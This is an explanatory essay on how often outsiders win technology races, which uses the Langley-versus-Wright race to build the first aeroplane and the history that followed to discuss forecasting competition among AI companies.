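# How often outsiders win technology races, and what the flying machine shows

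## What the question asks

A technology race is a contest in which two or more parties knowingly try to reach the same technical goal first. It usually has a favourite, the competitor that informed people thought most likely to win before the result was known. An outsider is a competitor that they ranked well below the favourite or had never heard of. The best-known victory by an outsider is the invention of the aeroplane. Samuel Langley, secretary of the Smithsonian Institution in Washington, had scientific standing and $50,000 of government money, but his piloted machine failed twice in 1903, the second time on 8 December. Nine days later Wilbur and Orville Wright, two bicycle makers from Ohio, flew at Kitty Hawk in North Carolina.

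People now apply this story to artificial intelligence. They argue, roughly, that Langley had money, standing and the state behind him and still lost to two bicycle makers, so OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which have money and standing today, may lose too, perhaps to somebody few people are watching.

The general half of the argument is easy to find. Philippe Silberzahn (2026), in *Disruptive Innovation*, argues that the Wrights gained from having no reputation to protect. They could fail in private and try again, while Langley failed in front of journalists and could go back to a distinguished career. Silberzahn concludes that a society that wants to keep innovating has to bet on underdogs. Gingrich 360's *Greatest American Inventions*, the notes to a podcast by the American politician Newt Gingrich, calls the flight "proof that outsiders willing to do the work can rewrite the rules". Neither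 applies the lesson to AI companies. GV's *Better Wings* comes closer. GV, the venture capital arm of Google's parent company, explains there why it invested in a young AI company called Flapping Airplanes, and argues that the next leap will come from a different approach and not from a bigger cluster of computers. GV has money riding on that argument, so the piece is an example of the claim and no evidence for it. (Flapping wings, as it happens, did not win the original race.)

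On the blog Observational Epidemiology, *Are LLMs a Langley steam plane?* (2025) asks whether large language models, the text-generating systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals, resemble the steam-powered craft that Langley flew without a pilot in 1896, which was well engineered but a dead end. The blogger leans towards yes. A follow-up, *Aerodromes and LLMs* (2026), warns against putting all available resources into the front-runner.

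That claim is about a technique, though, while the other writers' claim is about competitors. A competitor can abandon a losing technique in good time and still fail, as Langley did. *Aerodromes and LLMs* itself reports that he had seen that steam would lose, and that by 1901 he had commissioned an internal combustion engine for his piloted machine. An AI company could also drop language models for whatever replaces them, and keep its lead. So even a convincing case that language models are a dead end would not show that the companies now building them will lose.

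### One case and a frequency

The Wrights' success proves that a favourite can lose, but a forecaster needs to know how often that happens, which one case can't show.

Forecasters usually start from a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurred in a set of past cases, called the reference class. Suppose a reference class of 20 past technology races includes 7 upsets, meaning races the favourite lost. The base rate of upsets is then 35%. A forecaster facing a new race of the same kind would start at 35% and adjust for whatever is special about it, such as an unusually large lead.

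The same calculation on the flying machine alone gives 1 out of 1, or 100%, which nobody believes. One case is too small a sample, but a more serious problem is that it was selected for its outcome. People tell the story because the favourite lost, and a race that the favourite won on schedule is less interesting to retell. If favourites lost only one race in 20, the chance of at least one upset would still be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, over 20 races, and above 99% over 100 races. So even if outsiders rarely won, there would almost certainly be a story as good as the Wrights' for people to retell.

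A longer list of upsets still can't show how often early leaders lose, because it leaves out the leaders who stayed in front. Noah Smith (2026), in *What if AI succeeds but OpenAI fails?*, lists only companies that lost. Yahoo lost its early lead on the internet, and BlackBerry, Motorola and Nokia lost the smartphone business. He also mentions Studebaker cars and Convair airliners. But Smith claims only that it would not be unprecedented for OpenAI to lose, and his list is enough to support that.

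Even a proper count leaves a lot of uncertainty. If the 20 invented races were a random sample from a much larger set, 7 upsets would give a 95% confidence interval of about 18% to 57% for the true rate. The choice of reference class can matter more than the arithmetic. Suppose 8 of the 20 races were for prizes and had 5 upsets, while the other 12 were between state programmes and had 2. The base rate would then be 63% for prize races and 17% for races between state programmes. Anyone applying these figures to AI must first decide which kind of race AI resembles, and people who already have a view about the answer will be tempted to choose the class that supports it.

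### Three questions in one claim

"Langley lost to the Wrights" reports three things at once: the favourite lost, an outsider won, and that outsider was the Wright brothers. Since a single event settled all of them in 1903, it is easy to slide from one to the next. Before a race ends they are separate questions with separate odds:

- Does the favourite lose?
- Does some outsider win?
- Does this particular outsider win?

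In a hypothetical race, one favourite has a 40% chance of winning and thirty outsiders have a 2% chance each. The favourite is twenty times as likely to win as any other competitor, but it is still more likely to lose than to win, because the outsiders' chances add up to 60%. Someone who says "the favourite will probably lose" and someone who says "no one is more likely to win than the favourite" are therefore both right, and they could argue despite agreeing on every number.

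The third question is how likely one particular outsider is to win. Here this per-competitor chance is 2%, while the chance that some outsider wins is 60%. It is therefore a mistake to infer from "some outsider will probably win" that "this outsider has a good chance." The Wright story makes this mistake easy because everyone who tells it already knows which outsider won.

The first two questions have the same answer in that field because every rival is an outsider, which is seldom true of real fields. *Five Smart Men Who Didn't Invent the Airplane* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1990) is about Thomas Edison, Hiram Maxim, Alexander Graham Bell, Octave Chanute and Langley, who were all famous and all convinced that human flight was possible. If Bell had flown first, Langley would have lost, but not to an outsider. Suppose the invented favourite keeps its 40% but now has two strong rivals at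 15% each, which leaves thirty outsiders with 1% each.

| Question | Favourite and thirty outsiders | Favourite, two strong rivals and thirty outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Does the favourite lose? | 60% | 60% |
| Does some outsider win? | 60% | 30% |
| Does one named outsider win? | 2% | 1% |

The favourite is as likely to lose as before, but an outsider is half as likely to win. AI today looks more like the right-hand column than the left in its general pattern, though not necessarily in its numbers. If Google or Anthropic overtakes OpenAI, a favourite may have lost, but not to an outsider like the Wright brothers.

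Which question matters depends on who is asking. Silberzahn's advice to bet on underdogs is meant for a society, which can back thirty of them at once, as can an investment fund. Axios' *AI race's winner might not yet be born* (2025) describes venture capital as a bet in which most of the companies will fail and a few investors will make a fortune by owning an early stake in the one that doesn't. An engineer choosing an employer has to pick one company, and the 60% figure doesn't help with that choice.

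Axios points out that when Netscape and Microsoft were fighting over the web browser in 1996 or 1997, the company that would end up with the most popular browser did not yet exist. A forecaster who divides 100% of the probability among today's AI companies implicitly gives zero to any company founded later, so some of the probability has to go to "none of these".

### First to the goal, and leader afterwards

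The browser story also shows that "win" can mean different things. Netscape opened up the market, and its 1995 share offering astonished investors. Microsoft's Internet Explorer flopped at first, then improved and overtook Netscape, helped by Microsoft's hold on the operating system. Google's Chrome, introduced only in 2008, is now far ahead. But by the time it took the lead, Axios notes, winning was worth less, because smartphone apps had taken over much of the browser's role as the way into the internet.

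Netscape won the browser race if winning means setting off the mass market. Microsoft was the winner a few years later, and Google is today. None of these wins is much like Kitty Hawk. Microsoft was already a giant when it beat Netscape. Google did not exist when the contest began, but it was one of the richest companies in the world by 2008, when it entered the browser market from a neighboring industry.

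Aviation shows the same gap between being first and staying ahead. Scientific American's *Race to the Sky* recounts that Glenn Curtiss, another American aircraft builder, won a trophy for a flight of 5,090 feet in 1908, and won it again in 1909 and 1910, when he flew 71.5 miles. A trophy is a rough measure of leadership, and a Wright aeroplane crossed the United States in 1911, taking 49 days and crashing 15 times. Still, a forecaster who had correctly picked the Wrights to fly first could not have known from that who would be ahead in 1910.

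Some people in AI think the two questions are the same. When Smith raised his worries about OpenAI's costs and competition with current and former employees, they answered that none of it mattered because OpenAI would be the first to reach artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Smith distinguishes three meanings of AGI: AI that is better than people at most or all reasoning, AI that replaces most human jobs, and a superintelligence far beyond human understanding that arrives more or less overnight. Only under the third meaning would a one-day lead settle everything for good. He compares the belief to Pascal's Wager and finds nothing in AI's progress so far to suggest such a sudden arrival. If he is right, "who gets to AGI first?" and "who leads the AI industry in ten years?" need separate forecasts, and the first question can't be answered until AGI is defined.

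### The objection that most technologies are not races

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, goes further in *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, a post from the period between GPT-4 and GPT-5. He asks who won the electricity race. Perhaps it was Edison, who got rich, but every developed country now has electricity and the balance of power did not change. He asks the same about cars (Karl Benz or Henry Ford?) and computers (Charles Babbage, Alan Turing or Bill Gates?) and finds no clear winner, because many small improvements separated the first prototype from the product everyone uses, with no point at which anyone had won.

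Nuclear weapons are Alexander's main exception. He calls them a binary technology because a country either has them or doesn't, and there is no slightly worse version that destroys half a city. Most military technology is more like the stealth bomber, where the country that is behind has somewhat worse planes. Alexander puts AI with the bomber, since a company two years behind has a worse model but still has one. The exception would be what he calls a hard takeoff, in which an AI crosses some threshold and then improves itself repeatedly at enormous speed. He was sceptical of that because he thought computing power often limits progress.

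He was arguing against the claim that delaying AI for safety would let China win, and he thought the people who made it were being inconsistent. Coming second does little harm if AI is an ordinary technology, and if coming second would be fatal, then making sure AI does what its builders want is even more urgent. In a later post, *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, he grants that the more important AI is, the more it matters who gets it first, but argues that safety measures cost too little to determine who wins.

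An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, predicts that Chinese laboratories will follow closely even if American ones reach superintelligence, much as the United States failed to keep the atomic bomb to itself. It says there is no race with a "clear end point or a shiny medal for first ...". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* questions whether both sides are racing at all. It says American technology companies have promoted the idea of a race with China since 2018, often to fend off regulation, and reports evidence that the idea misrepresents what China is trying to do. This matters for the definition of a race, which requires parties who knowingly pursue the same goal. Alexander has the same reservation about radar, where the British may have "won" a race that their enemies didn't know existed.

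The objection is strongest against "who will win AI?", which has no more of an answer than "who won electricity?" It is weak against questions about specific goals, which can have a finishing line even when the technology does not. Aviation had no end point, yet "who will first make a controlled, powered flight with a person aboard?" had an answer with a date. "Which organisation will first build a system that can do a stated list of jobs as well as a professional?" is a question of the same type, provided someone fixes the list and the test beforehand. Alexander could accept that this is a race and deny only that coming first matters much.

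"Which company will have the most capable model at the end of 2028?" is a third sort of question. A forecaster can settle it with an agreed measure on an agreed date, although there is no finish line and the ranking may change again a month later. Past changes of leadership within an industry are a better reference class for this sort of question than the first flight at Kitty Hawk.

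## The race to build a flying machine, 1891 to 1908

In the mid-1890s at least six serious experimenters in four countries were trying to get a person into the air on wings, and the Wright brothers were not yet among them. It wasn't a respectable thing to attempt. Langley and Manly, in *Langley Memoir on Mechanical Flight, Parts I and II*, the Smithsonian's record of Langley's project, recall that people generally thought the subject fitter for charlatans than for men of science. (Charles Manly was Langley's chief assistant and, in the end, his pilot.)

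*The Early History of the Airplane*, a collection of essays by the Wright brothers, divides the experimenters into two schools. Samuel Langley and Hiram Maxim concentrated on powered flight, while Otto Lilienthal in Germany and Octave Chanute in Chicago concentrated on gliding, which let a person learn to balance in the air before adding an engine. The Wrights sided with the second school, partly because they disliked the waste of mounting "delicate and costly machinery on wings which no one knew how to manage".

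| Experimenter | Money and backer | Public standing | Approach | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Otto Lilienthal (Germany) | His own; he owned an engineering works | Famous for photographs of his glides | Gliders, balanced by shifting his body | Died after a crash in 1896 |
| Clément Ader (France) | The French government | Known as an electrical engineer | Steam-powered, bat-like machines | A short hop in 1890; failed army trials in 1897 |
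| Hiram Maxim (Britain) | $100,000, according to Wright and Wright | Famous as inventor of the Maxim machine gun | A steam-powered machine of 8,000 pounds, run along a track | Lifted itself, crashed; he gave up |
| Percy Pilcher (Britain) | Largely his own | A young engineer, little known to the public | Gliders, with an engine to follow | Died after a crash in 1899 |
| Octave Chanute (United States) | His own | Eminent civil engineer and historian of flight | Gliders with two wings, one above the other | Stopped building, advised others |
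| Samuel Langley (United States) | $50,000 from the Army, according to Langley and Manly, and Smithsonian funds | Head of the Smithsonian | Powered models, then a large copy with a pilot | Two failed launches in 1903 |
| Wilbur and Orville Wright (United States) | Their own; often put at under $1,000 up to the first flight | Bicycle makers, unknown to the public | Control first, then gliders, then an engine | Flew on 17 December 1903 |

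By 1900 most of these people were no longer competing. Lilienthal and Pilcher were dead, Maxim and Ader had given up, and Chanute, now in his late sixties, was mostly encouraging younger people. Langley was still at work, largely in secret. The race that people remember, between Langley and the Wrights, was the last stage of this larger one.

### Langley's models and the Army's money

Langley had made his name in astronomy and physics before he turned to flight. He moved flat plates through the air on a long rotating arm, measured the forces on them, and announced in 1891 that one horsepower could carry a little over 200 pounds in level flight at about 40 miles an hour. That figure was for a bare plate, without the drag of a frame or pilot, but it suggested that a light enough engine would be enough to power a flying machine. Langley added that a real machine would also have to stay level,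 take off and land safely, which required skills that nobody had yet explored.

Langley then built unpiloted models, which failed for years. On 6 May 1896, a steam-driven model of about 25 pounds, Aerodrome No. 5, took off from a catapult on a houseboat in the Potomac River and flew about 3,300 feet. ("Aerodrome", from the Greek for "air runner", was Langley's word for a flying machine.) In November, No. 6 flew about 5,000 feet. Langley said no heavier-than-air machine had previously stayed up for more than a few seconds. Tom Crouch, a Smithsonian curator who has written several histories of early aviation, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that when the Wrights were deciding whether to take up the problem, it mattered to them that a man of Langley's reputation believed in flight and had flown models.

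Charles Walcott, an influential geologist and a friend of Langley, helped him get money from the War Department, according to Invention & Technology's *The Feud Between The Wright Brothers & The Smithsonian*. The Army's Board of Ordnance and Fortification allotted $25,000 in November 1898 and another $25,000 in December 1899. In return, Langley was to build and test a machine that could carry a person.

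He ordered the engine from the manufacturer Stephen Balzer, who could not meet the power and weight requirements in the contract, so Manly redesigned it. Manly's version had five cylinders set in a star around the crankshaft. It produced about 52 horsepower and weighed 120 pounds, which made it extraordinarily light for its power at the time. The work took years, and the full-sized Aerodrome was not ready until July 1903. The Board blamed the engine for the delay.

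The rest of the machine stayed close to the models. Peter Jakab, a curator at the National Air and Space Museum, told Smithsonian Magazine that Langley simply scaled them up and did not grasp how the loads on a structure grow with its size. If a builder makes every dimension of a machine four times as large, the wing area grows by a factor of 4², or 16, but the weight grows with the volume, by a factor of 4³, or 64. Each square foot of wing must then carry four times as much. The Wrights had met the same problem as boys, when their larger copies of a toy helicopter flew worse than the original. Making the parts thinner saves weight but also makes them weaker. Major Montgomery Macomb, who watched both of Langley's launches for the Army, reported that the need for lightness had left an exceedingly small margin of safety and a machine too frail for any unusual strain.

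Langley meant the Aerodrome to balance itself. Its wings sloped upward in a shallow V so that it would tend to roll back if it tipped to one side, and a fixed-angle tail kept the nose from rising or dropping. Manly could adjust the tail with one wheel and a rudder with another, but he had no control for lifting a dropped wing. Invention & Technology describes him as little more than a helpless passenger.

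### Two launches from a houseboat

The first trial came on 7 October 1903 near Widewater, Virginia. Manly ran the engine up to full speed and gave the order to release the catapult, and the machine covered 60 feet of track in three seconds. At the end he felt a shock, then a moment of free movement, and then realised that he was pointing steeply downward. He turned the tail wheel as far as it would go, with no effect, and hit the river at an angle of about 45 degrees. Manly swam clear and climbed onto the wreck to wait for a boat. The first person he saw coming was a newspaper reporter. (Two days later an editorial in The New York Times suggested that a working flying machine might be a million years away or more.)

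The second trial took place in Washington on 8 December because Langley could not afford to wait for spring. The Army's money had run out nearly two years earlier, and he was unwilling to draw further on the Smithsonian fund he had used since then. Blocks of ice were floating in the river, and a gusty wind of 12 to 18 miles an hour kept changing direction. It was almost dark by the time the crew had fitted the wings, but Manly decided to go ahead.

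This time the tail dropped and dragged along the track before the machine had left it, and the rear wings collapsed. The nose rose until the machine stood vertically. The propellers held it there for a moment, and then it fell backwards into the river on top of Manly. He tore his jacket in two to free himself, swam out from underneath and came up against a block of ice.

The Board refused further money in March 1904, largely because it feared that Congress would cut its budget. Manly then found several rich men willing to fund the work, provided they could later make a business of the machine. Langley, who had never patented anything, refused those terms, and his refusal helped end the project. He died in 1906 without another trial.

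### Weak wings or a bad launch

On the afternoon of the October crash, Manly told reporters that he had balanced the machine wrongly, but he and Langley soon withdrew that explanation. When the crew examined the wreck, the foreman found signs that a pin at the foot of the front guy-post had caught on the launching car. The guy-post was a strut under the body that anchored the wires bracing the wings. Langley's team had designed the end of the track to drop away at launch, and with the pin still caught, the falling section had pulled the nose down. A photograph taken at that instant shows the post bent back by 30 degrees. Macomb accepted this explanation for the October crash. For the December crash, Manly had only eyewitness accounts and one newspaper photograph, and he admitted that the cause remained partly a mystery.

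Later engineers have mostly blamed the machine itself. A 1955 textbook on how structures bend in moving air suggested that the wings had suffered torsional divergence, in which air pressure twists a wing slightly and the twist changes the pressure, which twists the wing further until something breaks. NASA engineers who tested the restored wings in 1981 also found them too easy to twist. In 2004 Lorenzo Auriti and James DeLaurier of the University of Toronto tested models of the wings in a wind tunnel and concluded that the structure could not support the loads at launch.

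Both explanations may be right. A caught post would have pulled on the wires and twisted the wings, and stiffer wings might have survived. But if Auriti and DeLaurier are right, a clean launch would have ended in much the same way.

Manly disagreed to the end. He pointed to the French builder Louis Blériot, who in 1907 copied Langley's arrangement of one pair of wings behind another and made hops of up to 143 metres. Those hops are decent evidence for the arrangement but little evidence about the strength of Langley's wings, since Blériot had built his own.

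### The rebuilt Aerodrome of 1914

Walcott, who had succeeded Langley at the Smithsonian, tried to settle the matter in 1914 by having Glenn Curtiss fly Langley's old machine. Curtiss was a poor choice because he stood to gain if the test showed that another aeroplane could have flown before the Wrights'. Two months earlier, a court had found that he was infringing their patent.

Curtiss put the machine on floats and ran it across Lake Keuka in New York State in May and June. It left the water several times, but with Langley's engine it never stayed up for more than about five seconds. The Smithsonian nevertheless announced that the 1903 Aerodrome had proved itself, and later exhibited it as the first aeroplane "capable of sustained free flight" with a man aboard. Orville Wright was furious, and in 1928 he sent the 1903 Wright Flyer to a museum in London.

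The dispute lasted until 1942, when the Smithsonian's secretary, Charles Abbot, retracted the claim. His paper, *The 1914 Tests of the Langley "Aerodrome"*, included Orville's list comparing the 1903 machine with the one Curtiss flew on 35 points. Curtiss had reinforced the wings, moved the guy-posts back about 30 inches to stand directly under the main spars, reshaped the propellers and fitted a newer carburettor and ignition. He had also connected the tail to controls in front of the pilot. The weight with a pilot had risen from 850 pounds to 1,170. Abbot also regretted that the Institution had hired a man who had just lost a lawsuit to the Wrights. The Flyer came back to Washington in 1948.

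By then the claim had spread widely. *Samuel Pierpoint Langley*, a chapter from an old history of aviation, states that later work "proved conclusively" that the Aerodrome could fly, and attributes the Wrights' victory to Langley's persistent bad luck.

The Smithsonian did not advertise Curtiss's most useful experiment. In June 1915 his crew replaced the new rear supports with something close to Langley's original post, and the rear wings collapsed, as they had in December 1903. Orville's brother Lorin, who was visiting under an assumed name, saw it happen, according to *The Wright/Smithsonian Controversy*. The engine was producing only about 35 horsepower by 1914, and a later 80-horsepower replacement did keep the machine in the air, so the tests leave open whether the original 52 horsepower would have been enough. But the 1915 collapse and the wind-tunnel work both suggest that the wings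 were too weak, so the launching gear alone looks like a poor explanation of Langley's failure.

### How the Wrights learned to steer

The Wrights began reading about flight after Lilienthal's death in 1896. In 1899 Wilbur wrote to the Smithsonian, Langley's institution, for advice on what to read, and some of the pamphlets the brothers studied came from there. That summer they tested their main idea for control on a kite.

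Wilbur sorted the difficulties into three groups: making wings that lift, making an engine light enough to drive them, and balancing and steering the machine in the air. He thought other people had already partly solved the first two. Maxim's machine, for example, had lifted four tons, but it failed because its crew couldn't balance or steer it. Nobody had solved the third, and Wilbur believed the reason was lack of practice. By the brothers' reckoning, Lilienthal had spent only about five hours in the air in five years, ten seconds at a time.

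An aircraft can rotate in three ways. It can pitch (nose up or down), roll (one wing rises while the other drops) and yaw (nose left or right). Three-axis control means the pilot can start and stop each of these movements.

A wing moving through the air gets an upward push, called lift, and within limits this lift increases as the wing's front edge tilts further up. All the controls depend on this. The Wrights put a small horizontal surface in front of the main wings, and the pilot tilted it to raise or lower the nose. To control roll, they ran wires that let the pilot twist the wings, so that one side met the air at a steeper angle than the other, got more lift and rose. Most modern aeroplanes create this difference in lift with hinged flaps called ailerons.

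A pilot also uses roll control to turn, leaning the aeroplane much as a cyclist leans into a bend. Lift points straight up when the wings are level, but when the machine leans, part of the lift points sideways and pulls it round.

In 1901 the brothers discovered a problem with twisting the wings. The steeper wing also met more air resistance, or drag, which slowed it and reduced its lift. As a result, the wing that should have risen sometimes dropped, and the glider turned the wrong way. A fixed vertical fin at the back made this dangerously worse. The brothers solved the problem with a movable rudder that worked together with the wing twisting and kept the uneven drag from pulling the nose around.

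Langley's machine had some control of pitch and yaw but none of roll. The Wright brothers considered V-shaped, self-righting wings like his but rejected them because they expected such a machine to rock from side to side and be safe only in calm air. They designed their own machine to right itself as little as possible and left the balancing to the pilot. This made it harder to fly, so they needed many hours of practice.

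### Tables that gave the wrong lift

The Wright brothers had planned to get hours of practice at Kitty Hawk by flying a glider like a kite, on a rope in a steady wind, with one of them aboard. In 1900 the glider lifted far less than they had calculated, and they got about two minutes of practice. In 1901 they returned with a glider almost twice as large, and the result was just as bad.

The calculation went like this. Experimenters at the time worked out lift, in pounds, from the formula

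lift = k × S × V² × c

where S is the area of the wings in square feet, V is the speed of the wind in miles an hour, k is the pressure of a one-mile-an-hour wind on one square foot of flat plate, and c corrects for the shape and angle of the wing. The accepted value of k was 0.005, and Lilienthal's table gave 0.545 for c at an angle of three degrees. With 308 square feet of wing in a 17-mile-an-hour wind, lift should have been 0.005 × 308 × 17² × 0.545, or about 243 pounds. The glider and its pilot weighed 240, so it should just have flown. In fact the wind would not even hold up the empty glider, which weighed 100.

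Wilbur found several errors whose effects multiplied. The brothers' instrument had overstated the wind speed by nearly 15%. The accepted k was at least 20% too high, and Lilienthal's c was nearly 50% higher than the brothers' own measurements indicated. With all three corrected, the same formula gives about 100 pounds of lift. Setting one wing above the other reduced the lift a little further.

The Wright brothers stopped trusting other people's figures. Back in Dayton they built a small wind tunnel and measured nearly 50 miniature wings at angles from zero to 45 degrees, in steps of two and a half degrees. They doubted one odd result, in which a square plate seemed to get more pressure at 30 degrees than at 45. To check it, they mounted two plates on a weather vane so that the vane would point to one side of the wind if the measurement was right, and it did.

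The Wright brothers designed their 1902 glider from their own tables, and it worked. They made nearly 1,000 glides in September and October, several of over 600 feet and some against winds of 36 miles an hour. By the end of that season they had most of what Langley lacked, though they had not yet bought or built an engine.

### An engine, two propellers and four flights

The Wrights expected the propellers to be easy because shipbuilders had been using screws for a century, but they found that shipbuilders had only rules of thumb. They decided to treat a propeller as a wing that travels in a spiral, which let them use their wind-tunnel tables, and then argued about it for months. By their own account, they sometimes converted each other and kept disagreeing with their positions swapped. The propellers they designed turned 66% of the engine's power into useful work. They estimated that this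 was a third more than Maxim or Langley had managed, which would put those two at about 50%.

Wright (1913), in *How We Made the First Flight*, describes how the brothers wrote to several car and engine makers asking for an eight-horsepower engine that weighed no more than 200 pounds. Most were too busy. The brothers then designed their own, and Charles Taylor, the mechanic in their bicycle shop, did the machine work. They had it running on a bench in six weeks. It gave 16 horsepower for a few seconds and then settled at 12. They later learned that this was poor for an engine of its size, but it was more than they needed.

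Langley's Aerodrome had over four times as much power as the Wrights' Flyer, which was of similar weight. With a pilot aboard, the Aerodrome weighed about 16 pounds per horsepower and the Flyer over 60. Good wings and propellers let the Wrights fly with so little power.

The Wright brothers reached camp on 25 September 1903 and spent most of the autumn on repairs. Storms damaged the buildings. The propeller shafts broke, and the brothers sent them back to Dayton. Then the sprockets kept working loose until the brothers stuck them on with bicycle tyre cement. On 28 November they found another cracked shaft, and Orville went home to make stronger ones. He returned on 11 December, three days after Langley's second crash.

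Wilbur won the toss for the first attempt, on 14 December. He pointed the nose up too sharply, stalled and came down after three and a half seconds, breaking a few parts. Repairs took two days. On the morning of 17 December, in a freezing wind of more than 20 miles an hour, Orville flew for 12 seconds and covered about 120 feet over the ground. The brothers took turns for three more flights. In the last, Wilbur flew 852 feet in 59 seconds. Because he was flying into the wind, he had travelled about half a mile through the air. Then a gust rolled the parked machine over and wrecked it.

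American Heritage notes that this machine was hard to control, often dived into the sand and could not yet turn. The brothers spent the next two years working on those faults at Huffman Prairie, a field outside Dayton. They invited the press at the start of the 1904 season, but the engine ran badly and the machine slid off the end of its track, and reporters mostly stayed away after that. When the brothers began to fly in circles, they found that the machine sometimes rolled over in a turn whatever the pilot did. They had fixed this by the end of September 1905, and on 5 October Wilbur flew about 24 miles in 39 minutes. A forecaster dating the first practical aeroplane, rather than the first flight, should probably use 5 October 1905.

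### What each side spent

According to one common account, the Wrights spent under $1,000 on the Flyer. In others, that sum covers all their experiments from 1900 to 1903, including train fares. Langley spent $50,000 from the Army and about $20,000 from the Smithsonian, so he is usually said to have spent about 70 times as much as the Wrights.

The two totals do not cover the same things. Langley's includes several years of workmen's wages, the development of a new engine, a houseboat with a catapult, and tugs to move it. The Wrights' leaves out their own time, which was most of what they put in. Wright (1914), in *How I Learned to Fly*, recalls that the experiments began as something to do with their holidays. They also already had a workshop, and they got free help from Chanute, from one of his employees and from the crew of the local lifeboat station. Later a Dayton landowner let them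 use his field. Their total also stops in 1903, before two more years of building and flying. They say that after the first powered flight they gave up their business to put all their time and capital into the aeroplane.

If each brother gave the equivalent of two full working years up to 1903 and could have earned $900 a year, their time would add $3,600 to the cost and bring the ratio down from 70 to 1 to about 15 to 1. These figures are invented, but no plausible wage would close the gap. The Wrights did spend much less, though more than people usually say.

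### Why the Wrights got there

Four explanations for the Wright brothers' success are common: they worked on the problems in the right order, they could fail often and keep going, they were unusually good at the work, or they were lucky. One way to test an explanation is to look for a competitor who had the same advantage and lost.

The Wrights themselves credited their success to the order in which they worked, with control first and the engine later. The comparison with Langley supports this, because he spent years on an excellent engine for an airframe that could not use it. But Lilienthal, Pilcher and Chanute had also started with gliders, and none of them reached powered flight. They balanced by shifting the pilot's weight, which has less effect as a machine gets larger. An inventor who started with control therefore also needed a method that would still work on a machine big enough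 to carry an engine.

The Wrights gained a great deal from trials that were quick and easy to repeat. A bad glide ended in sand, and the failed powered attempt of 14 December delayed them only two days, whereas each of Langley's attempts with a pilot wrecked the machine. If every attempt had an independent one-in-five chance of success, two attempts would give a 36% chance of at least one success, and twenty would give about 99%. This understates the difference, because the Wrights learned something about flying from each glide, while Manly could not learn to fly from either of Langley's crashes. Langley did run many easily repeated trials of his models, but with nobody aboard he couldn't test whether a pilot could control the machine.

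The evidence for skill is what happened when other people had the same information. Chanute described the Wrights' gliders to French experimenters in 1903, and several of them built imitations. The copies flew badly, and French pilots could not match the brothers' control until after they had watched Wilbur fly in 1908. The work on the tables and propellers also went well beyond patience or a good choice of problem. (How much all these experimenters gained from shared knowledge, on which the economist Peter Meyer has collected data, is a separate matter.)

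Luck had some part in the outcome. Accidents killed Lilienthal and Pilcher, and Pilcher had been preparing a powered machine when he died. The Wrights took similar risks and survived. Their last broken shaft could easily have delayed the first flight until 1904, but that would only have mattered if somebody else was about to fly, and nobody seems to have been. Langley had no money left, and his wings were probably too weak. Even if Manly had flown straight ahead for a minute, Langley would have had the first flight but no way to control a roll, and the Wrights would very likely have been ahead by 1905. So luck could have changed who flew first, but it is a much weaker explanation of who built the first practical aeroplane.

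### Rival claims to the first flight

Most aviation historians reject the claim that Gustave Whitehead, a German immigrant in Connecticut, flew before the Wrights. Whitehead said he had flown in August 1901. A local newspaper reported it, and in 2013 the editor of the yearbook *Jane's All the World's Aircraft* endorsed the claim. His supporters also point out that the agreement that brought the Flyer back in 1948 forbids the Smithsonian to credit anyone else with an earlier flight. That is a fair reason to distrust the Smithsonian on this subject, but it isn't evidence that Whitehead flew. No clear photograph shows him in powered flight, and his later machines did not fly.

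The case for Alberto Santos-Dumont, a Brazilian living in Paris, depends on how the first flight is defined. In the autumn of 1906 he made short flights in front of a crowd and official observers, the longest of about 220 metres. Nobody doubts that he flew, or that the Wrights had flown much further by then. His supporters argue that he took off on wheels from level ground, while the Wrights used a rail and a strong headwind (and from 1904 often a catapult). The Flyer passes the Wrights' own test, which was that a machine with a person aboard should rise under its own power, fly on without losing speed and land at a point as high as the start. A rule that required wheels or official witnesses would give a different winner.

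### How the Wrights lost their lead

After October 1905 the brothers did not fly for two and a half years. They feared that rivals would copy their machine, so they would not show it to buyers who had not signed a contract, and the buyers did not want to sign for a machine they had not seen. The first popular account of their methods, *The Wright Brothers Aeroplane* (Wright and Wright, 1908), did not appear until September 1908, in The Century Magazine.

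By then they had a contract with the US Army for a machine that could carry two people at 40 miles an hour, with enough fuel for 125 miles. In August 1908 Wilbur flew in public near Le Mans in France, banking and circling in a way that astonished the French pilots. In September Orville made flights of more than an hour for the Army near Washington. Then a propeller failed on a later flight, and the crash killed his passenger, Lieutenant Thomas Selfridge. The flights in France and Washington ended most of the doubts about the brothers and let their competitors see clearly what they were doing.

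The others caught up quickly. Blériot flew across the English Channel in July 1909, and in August Curtiss won the main speed race at the first great international air meeting, at Reims. The Wrights sued Curtiss that year. Their patent described twisting the wings, and they argued that it also covered the ailerons Curtiss used. They won in 1913, and in January 1914 an appeal court agreed, calling them "pioneers in the practical art of flying with heavier-than-air machines". Wilbur had died of typhoid in 1912, after spending much of his last years on the lawsuits. Curtiss changed his controls slightly and kept selling, and the dispute continued until 1917, when the United States entered the First World War and the manufacturers pooled their patents.

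The Wright company's aeroplanes fell behind as it went on selling machines with twisting wings and propellers behind the pilot, while competitors moved to ailerons and put the engine in front. In early 1914 the US Army stopped flying aeroplanes with rear propellers, including the Wrights', after a series of fatal crashes. People often blame the patent suits for the brothers' decline and for the weakness of American aviation in general. The suits took up time that Wilbur could have spent on design, but they don't explain why the company's aeroplanes fell behind. Government demand mattered as well, since European governments were buying aircraft by the hundred and Washington was buying very few.

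By 1914 European aeroplanes held the main world records, and France had the strongest aircraft industry. Curtiss was the leading manufacturer in the United States and sold flying boats to navies, among other buyers. Orville sold the Wright company in 1915.

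## How to classify the favourite, the outsider and the win

People who tell the story of the flying machine usually treat Langley as the favourite and the Wrights as outsiders. Both labels are partly right, but they depend on the year, on whose opinion counts and on what the race was for. Anyone counting upsets across many races has to settle these points the same way every time, preferably before checking who won. Six rules cover most of it:

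1. Fix the date of judgement by an event that people could see at the time.
2. Name the favourite only from what people wrote before they knew the result.
3. Score money, expert standing and public commitment separately.
4. Define the win so that a stranger could check it.
5. Admit races to the list whoever won them.
6. Count all the competitors, including those whom nobody remembers.

### Langley's position in 1896, 1898 and 1902

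The date of judgement is the day on which an imaginary forecaster has to name the favourite. A public event, such as the announcement of a prize or a government's decision to pay for an attempt, is a better choice than "one year before the win", because nobody at the time could have known that the win was a year away.

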